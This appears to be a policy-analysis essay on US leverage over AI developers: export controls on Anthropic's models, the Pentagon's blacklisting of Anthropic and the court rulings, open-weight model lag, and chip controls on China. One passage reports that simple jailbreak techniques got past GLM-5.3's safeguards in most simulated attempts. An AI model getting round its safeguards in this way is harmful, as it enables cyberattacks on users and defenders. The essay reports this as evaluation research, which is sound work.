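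The other answer, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some of the model's outputs could themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to develop cyberattack tools. That would be a better argument for blocking those outputs than for blocking all foreign use, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority to regulate remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, and the court could have settled the question. But the government lifted the controls a week later,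 which may leave the judge with nothing to decide.

These doubts were of little help to Anthropic on the night of June 12, because it faced criminal penalties immediately and a lawsuit could have taken months. A threat with a weak legal basis can still work if obeying would hurt the developer less than waiting for a judge. It would be less effective against a developer with time to prepare a case, or after a court had already ruled against the government.

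### OpenAI agrees to a limited launch

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to hold back a model before launch. OpenAI complied, releasing GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on June 26, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

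OpenAI made clear that it would have preferred an open launch. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that the process behind its limited launch shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI had agreed to it because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks. CAISI did further testing while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company then announced a public launch for July 9, thirteen days after the limited one. It is unclear whether the extra tests found anything that needed fixing.

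The simple model can explain why Anthropic refused and OpenAI agreed. Let V be the value of selling the model freely and S the value of the business that remains under controls. As before, V − S is 4, C is 1 and f is 0.1. The government already knew about both models, so d is 1. If Anthropic put the chance that the government would act at 20 percent, the threatened loss was (0.2 − 0.1) × 4 = 0.4, which is less than C, so refusing made sense. Two weeks later, OpenAI had seen the government act. If it put the chance at 80 percent, the threatened loss was (0.8 − 0.1) × 4 = 2.8, which is more than C, so agreeing made sense.

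But complying was probably also less disruptive for OpenAI, because delaying a launch disappoints customers, whereas withdrawing a model breaks products that already depend on it. OpenAI was also on better terms with the administration. The two cases therefore can't show how much of OpenAI's cooperation was due to the order against Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework and the dispute over licensing

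The June 2 order had given federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing new models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The administration then kept the framework private. By September the large developers had read it but open-source developers largely had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. In early November, the White House's cyber office nevertheless declined to hand over key documents, according to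 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Critics from different political camps call the arrangement licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, argues in its post *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June 2 order actually set up an involuntary preapproval system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed it. The liberal Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion. The White House rejects this. The order rules out any mandatory licence, and when journalists reported that OpenAI had received a green light for GPT-5.6, an official answered that "no such permission is required or granted".

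The White House may be legally right, since no statute requires a developer to ask before releasing a model. But in June an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's procedure. This is a threat in the sense used throughout the sanctions literature, and it makes r well above zero even though the procedure is nominally voluntary.

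A formal licence would at least assure a developer that it could sell its product as long as it kept to the conditions. Under the present arrangement, a developer can submit its model early, wait for the tests, accept the government's list of customers and still receive no promise that the model will stay on the market. Lutnick made this explicit for Anthropic in his letter of June 26, which reserved the right to tighten the controls again "should circumstances change". Developers that haven't seen the framework are even worse off, because they can't tell whether it covers their next model.

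## When a supplier sets conditions for a state's military

Three months before the June export order, the American government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two conditions on the military use of Claude. Anthropic was trying to hold a state to safety commitments, but the state could impose much larger penalties than Anthropic could.

### Two limits that Anthropic couldn't enforce

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms allowed uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for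 Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of the two lawsuits that followed.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. After it handed the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it couldn't see the military's requests, change the model or shut it down. Like a chip maker, it could only refuse the next delivery. In the simple model, d was therefore close to zero. Setting d to 0 and keeping the other values from the original example gives a threatened loss of (0 × 0.8 − 0.1) × 4 = −0.4, so there is no threat.

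### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop its own partners and other agencies from working with it. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

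Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on March 3, and two days later the Pentagon told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

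According to *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (Kapoor, 2026), Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for confidential military use. But OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt.

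Hegseth's threat thus failed to change Anthropic's mind, and Anthropic's limits didn't stop the Pentagon from getting a frontier model on looser terms.

### Two laws and two results

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
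| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Judge Lin, in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the designation | April 8: the court left the designation in force |
| Decision | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

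Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The only remaining claim was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic, and Michael had complained in the memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a contract.

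Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, treated Anthropic's restrictions as a security risk by roughly this reasoning:

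1. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use.
2. In their dictionary senses, to manipulate something is to control it skilfully and to deny something is to decline to allow it. Neither requires a bad motive.
3. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had stopped government users more than once.
4. Anthropic can't change a model already in use, but it shapes each new version, and the military will need new versions.

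Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends on what the company does, not why it does it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The evidence for the third step looks weak. The incident that the government's lawyers cited repeatedly before Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem when it learned of it. The limits on surveillance and weapons, by contrast, were contract terms that Anthropic couldn't enforce through the software.

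Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law's list of dangers includes sabotage and malicious functions, she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the majority's reading could turn ordinary licence terms into security risks. For instance, a firm that sells satellite images but blurs certain sites also controls its product and declines to allow a use.

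The two courts disagree about the government's motive but not about the statutes, since Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and that Hegseth acted only after the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) includes the passage. This timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the punishment. It doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military, but that wider ban was before Lin, not the D.C. Circuit.

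On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

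For now, contractors can't use Claude on defence contracts but may use it for other work. Some may stop using it for that too. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### The military's argument

The Pentagon worries that a model might refuse an order during an operation. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", and that Claude might contain restrictions the government didn't know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Testing can't fully resolve this worry, because nobody can inspect a large model the way they would inspect hardware. Government lawyers called such models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon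 can't evaluate them that way, as quoted in NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

One conversation seems to have greatly increased this fear. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the contractor Palantir about Claude's role. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone at the company tried to stop it. A supplier can therefore alarm a military customer without making a threat, if the customer believes it might make one.

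Another argument concerns who should decide. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to the administration, says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Anthropic's board as they can a president who misuses AI in war.

These are good reasons for a military to keep its own copies of models, test every new version and have more than one supplier. They are weaker reasons for blacklisting Anthropic, because any developer could train an unwanted restriction into its next model. The Pentagon could reasonably think this more likely from a company that had objected to some uses, but a company that states its limits in a contract also lets the military plan around them. The government also did not act as if Claude were dangerous. In April it was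 discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

### The supplier's argument

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was technical. In emails to Michael, Amodei said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for this work, given the harm a mistake could cause. Manufacturers often set operating limits for machines they know well, and the Pentagon could have tested Amodei's claim itself.

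On surveillance, Anthropic relied mostly on the argument that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to stay within the law offers Americans too little protection. This argument is easier to attack, because it would have a company make up for what Congress hasn't done. Anthropic answered that it wasn't trying to command anyone. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, and the company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could stop buying Claude if it was dissatisfied.

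### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had more control over its product than Anthropic did, because the customer's data was stored on Microsoft's servers. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it ordered a second review.

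On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and used AI services. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's files. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI services for the unit because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity.

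By then the unit had reportedly moved its data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands. The Guardian's sources said it did so within days of the August report and planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. If so, the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft. The unit had time to move because Microsoft's decision came weeks after the report. As with Apple and Facebook, journalists had found the breach before the supplier acted.

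Israel doesn't seem to have retaliated. It still needed Microsoft's other services, and it has much less power over an American company than the US government does. Microsoft had also withdrawn only a few services from one unit, a much smaller step than refusing a contract term that a defence ministry wanted from every supplier.

### When a company can hold a state to conditions

Suppose a supplier values keeping a condition at K. Refusing to drop it costs the supplier a contract worth P, and the state retaliates with probability q, causing a further loss R. The supplier holds firm if

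K > P + q·R

Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million, and the company says the designation cost it billions. Suppose P is $200 million, R is $2 billion and q is 0.5. Keeping the condition then has an expected cost of $1.2 billion, six times that of losing the contract alone. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands and raises q to 0.8 for the next supplier, the expected cost rises to $1.8 billion. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

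Anthropic held firm, perhaps because its K was unusually high. It told the Pentagon that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started it. A company less attached to a condition, or one that depends on military contracts, would be much more likely to give in. A foreign government usually has a lower q or R, so suppliers should find it easier to set conditions for foreign militaries than for their own.

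Courts only partly reduce this imbalance. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, as MeriTalk reported. By the time the court ruled on the merits, the 180 days for removing Claude had passed. Lin acted much faster, but she couldn't rule on the designation made under the 2018 law, and even a complete victory wouldn't have forced the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

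A better contract could address some of the military's worries without dropping the limits. The supplier could commit to keeping deployed versions working, disclosing new restrictions before each update, and supporting the customer through a long transition if either side leaves. These terms would make a sudden cut-off much less likely, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that objects to the limits themselves.

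Rival suppliers are a harder problem, because a limit that only one developer insists on gives the military a reason to switch. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI had already made its own deal. Congress could remove this reason to switch by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude uses that broke those limits, whichever company supplied the model.

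## Whether the target can turn to other models or chips

The Pentagon could drop Claude because OpenAI was ready to sell it another model. A customer that loses access to every leading American model at once has to turn to one it can download. The harm to that customer depends on how far downloadable models are behind the leading ones. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than models.

### Three months behind, or seven

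*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

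The gap for Kimi was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, but it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The measure also covers only the past. A customer that lost access to Claude Fable 5.2, the leader with 368, would want to know when an open model will reach 368, and nobody can measure that yet.

Ergo scored about the same on this index as Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline on June 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, and anyone could download it by November 4 at the latest. These scores suggest that even if the June order had banned Fable 5 permanently, it would have denied foreigners that level of general ability for less than five months.

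In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. The best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Its score matched that of closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, gives other estimates, as do CAISI, the American testing body, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

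| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, on average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
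| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

Open models can be less far behind closed ones in hacking than in general work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in cyber and one from December 2025 overall.

The choice of tests explains part of the spread. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. AISI used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, plus simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan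 going, and it considers this result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

Developers also train their models for different purposes. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out in July. But in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, it scored 32.2 percent in cyber, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That weakness did little to protect anyone from hackers, who could download GLM-5.2 instead. A target will choose the best open model for its purpose, so the lag that matters is the shortest one for that purpose.

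The gap was once much larger. According to SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip research firm, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, sixteen months after its launch. They took about seven months to match GPT-4o. Since then, most estimates of the gap have been between three and seven months, though AISI's cyber figures for 2025 were six to ten. There is little sign that the gap is shrinking steadily towards zero.

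### What a few months are worth

Suppose a deployer loses 0.5, in the units of the simple model, for each month it is behind the frontier. A three-month lag then makes V − S equal to 1.5 and the threatened loss 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. With a lag of six and a half months, the threatened loss is 0.3 × 3.25 = 0.975. Neither loss outweighs a compliance cost of 1.

Moving to another model also takes work. If that work adds 2 to the deployer's loss, a three-month lag is enough after all, because 0.3 × (1.5 + 2) = 1.05. But this assumes that all closed suppliers act together. If only Anthropic cuts the deployer off, the deployer can move to OpenAI or Google with hardly any lag, and the threatened loss falls to about 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the work of switching could matter as much as the quality of the substitute.

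Some customers also lose much more per month than others. The newsletter Interconnects says that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it. A company that sorts customer complaints may lose nothing by using a model only as capable as last spring's best. But a company that sells a coding agent could lose its customers within weeks if its competitors have the newest models.

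Open models' lower prices narrow the gap further. One of AISI's long attack simulations cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The newest open models aren't always so cheap. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

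Revoking access incapacitates the target only if no substitute is good enough to do the harm. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to build sophisticated ones. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack.

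Closing a hacker's Claude account in April 2026 therefore denied them a capability they couldn't get from a downloadable model. By the autumn, it denied them much less. The cut-off still had a real but temporary benefit, because it gave defenders several months to repair their software.

### American companies that already use Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two U.S. House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen had asked three American companies which Chinese models they used and why. The companies' answers are some of the best public evidence of how hard it is to switch models.

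Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. One of them is part of a larger system, and DoorDash estimated that replacing it could take six months. It could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

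The time needed to replace a model varies widely within DoorDash, from six months for one model to almost none for the rest. A supplier that threatens DoorDash would need to know which models are hard for the company to replace, and DoorDash has good reason not to tell it.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees had begun asking about this use of Chinese models in April, so it was not a reaction to the June order. The companies' choice shows that American developers can lose leverage over customers they have never threatened.

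*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models could take years, as it did with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and that Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The chairmen want the federal government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. If Congress did that without an equally good American open model to replace them, S would fall for the affected companies, and American developers' threats to revoke access would become stronger.

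Chinese suppliers can also change their terms. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The copies that Airbnb and DoorDash already hold would keep working, but without a replacement, a copy that is three months behind the frontier today will be nine months behind in six months.

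### A downloaded model still needs chips

*China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies run the model too, but someone has to own the computers it runs on, and most of the best AI chips come from Nvidia.

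A small firm can easily rent enough chips to run one copy of an open model. A country that wants to serve millions of people, or train its own frontier model, needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and can't hide an order of that size. G42 and China both depended on American chips and responded in opposite ways when the US government restricted their access.

### G42 chooses American chips

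G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. The company used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology firms, and American officials worried that it might pass American technology to China. In 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the Emirates, so G42 could no longer buy them without American approval.

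In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both the US and China. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its shares in Chinese companies. In April Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also accepted security rules negotiated with the US and UAE governments.

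The large shipments of chips took longer. In November 2025, almost two years after Xiao's announcement, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By then the Emirates had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, so giving up Chinese hardware can't have been the only reason for the approval.

This is good evidence that conditional access can change what a company does. G42 gave up something it had, at a known cost, in return for an investment from Microsoft within months and chips later. The early money probably made the long wait for chips easier to accept. G42's alternative was also poor, because Huawei could barely make enough chips for China. But the United States was asking G42 to change partners, not to test its models or report accidents. An outsider would find compliance with those safety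 demands much harder to check, so the G42 case is weak evidence that conditional access would work for them too.

The Emirates had refused a similar demand a few years earlier. The United States wanted Huawei equipment removed from the country's mobile networks before selling it F-35 fighter jets. The Emirates suspended the talks in December 2021 and ordered 80 Rafale jets from France the same month. Replacing a national phone network would have cost far more than replacing one company's servers, and France offered a usable substitute for the F-35.

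### China builds its own

In October 2022 the United States stopped the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China, along with many of the tools for making them, and it tightened the rules in each of the next two years. Unlike G42, China couldn't regain access by complying, because the United States demanded nothing of it in return. The controls were meant to incapacitate, by slowing China's military and AI development.

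China responded by buying what it still could. In 2023 its largest internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of the weaker Nvidia chips that the first rules still allowed, and Chinese chipmakers imported record amounts of machinery. Huawei also obtained perhaps two million or more chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip, that TSMC had made for another customer. Stockpiles delay the effect of a control, so Chinese output in the first year or two under the rules is a poor measure of what China can produce without help.

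China also expanded its own production. The chipmaker SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced printing machines from ASML, uses older ones to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. That works, but it is slower and wastes more silicon. Estimates of the result vary widely:

- Kessler, the export control chief, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.
- Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.
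- Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output would have about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Kessler was defending the controls and McGuire also argues for keeping them, but their figures are compatible with Bloomberg's. Huawei can triple its chip output and still fall further behind Nvidia if Nvidia's chips improve faster and Nvidia sells more of them. For a country that wants to train frontier models, its share of the world's computing power matters more than growth in its chip output.

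Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance depends on what would have happened without them. China had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and named chips as a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year, so the government wanted independence long before 2022. But most of its AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips, which were better and ran the software their engineers already knew. The controls forced those companies to become Huawei's customers, and their orders and complaints probably help Huawei more than another subsidy would.

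There is also good evidence that the controls slowed China down. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Two years later, Moonshot closed its subscription page, which suggests computing power was still scarce, although a sudden rush of customers could overwhelm an American company too.

These two findings are compatible. The controls seem to have led China to make a larger share of its own chips, while leaving it with less total computing power than it would otherwise have had. Chinese developers still came within a few months of the best American models, with some help from distillation. That may be an acceptable result for an American government that wants to limit China's computing power over the next few years, but it is a poor one for a government that hopes to use chips to make China keep a safety agreement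 in the 2030s, because each year of restrictions leaves it with less to withhold later.

China has shown that it will accept a loss now to depend less on the United States later. In the summer of 2025, Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. They may have been bargaining for something better. Even so, a sender can't threaten to withhold a product that the target is already turning down.

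China could also retaliate. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and machinery. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some car factories had to stop work within weeks. In the settlement that followed, the United States lifted new restrictions on chip design software. The United States later extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and shortly afterwards, in October, China announced much broader controls. Each side then suspended its new rules for a year.

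Rare earths don't help China train AI models, so they don't change S in the simple model. They lower r, because an American president who expects car factories to close is less likely to carry out a threat.

### Why the power of a hub wears away

In a 2019 article in International Security, Farrell and Newman call this kind of pressure weaponized interdependence. Trade and communication networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by joining where everyone else already is. Companies build these hubs for efficiency. A government can use one to watch others or shut them out, but only if it has legal power over the hub and the laws and agencies needed to use that power.

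SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, runs the messaging system that banks use for international payments. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Iran lost much of its ability to get paid for oil, and it later signed a nuclear agreement.

Farrell and Newman expect other states to look for ways around a hub after a government uses it this way, and several have tried. After the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up their own payment channel, INSTEX, to keep trading with Iran. It completed one transaction, for medical supplies, and closed in 2023. European companies were too afraid of losing the American market to use it. China's payment system, which opened in 2015, has grown much more, but it mainly handles payments in China's own currency.

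INSTEX is a reason not to take plans for independence at face value. Three rich governments had the motive, money and technical skill to build a payment network, but such a network is of little use until other banks join it, and theirs failed.

A company in Toronto can switch to Kimi without waiting for anyone else to switch, because the model works just as well for one user as for a million. Developers of frontier models are therefore much weaker hubs than SWIFT. Their customers stay mostly because of quality and habit, and both can change quickly.

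Chips are closer to what Farrell and Newman describe. Nvidia's software has become a standard because so many programmers use it, and a rival chip needs a similar community of programmers before most companies will buy it. Making the chips also requires machines that only ASML sells. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet produced a working chip with it, a goal the government had set for 2028. If they succeed, even after 2028, China will have a substitute for the part of the American-led supply chain that is hardest to replace.

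### What allies said and did after June 2026

The timing of the June order gave Chinese developers some publicity. GLM-5.2 won praise from prominent people in Silicon Valley while Washington was still debating what to do about Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Two weeks after the order, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already closed much of the gap. That was somewhat premature for hacking, where AISI still put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. AISI also cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 came close to doing so by September.

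Mark Carney's remark that Canada should diversify was the clearest statement from an allied leader. But the large plans that people cite as evidence of allies leaving American AI predate the order, including the C$2 billion programme for domestic computing capacity that Canada announced in December 2024.

| Plan | Announced | What it would replace | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's sovereign computing strategy | December 2024 | Some rented foreign computing | Imported chips |
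| Britain's plan to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 | January 2025 | Some rented foreign computing | Imported chips |
| The EU's AI gigafactories, with €20 billion in planned funding | February 2025 | American cloud services for training large models | About 100,000 advanced chips each |

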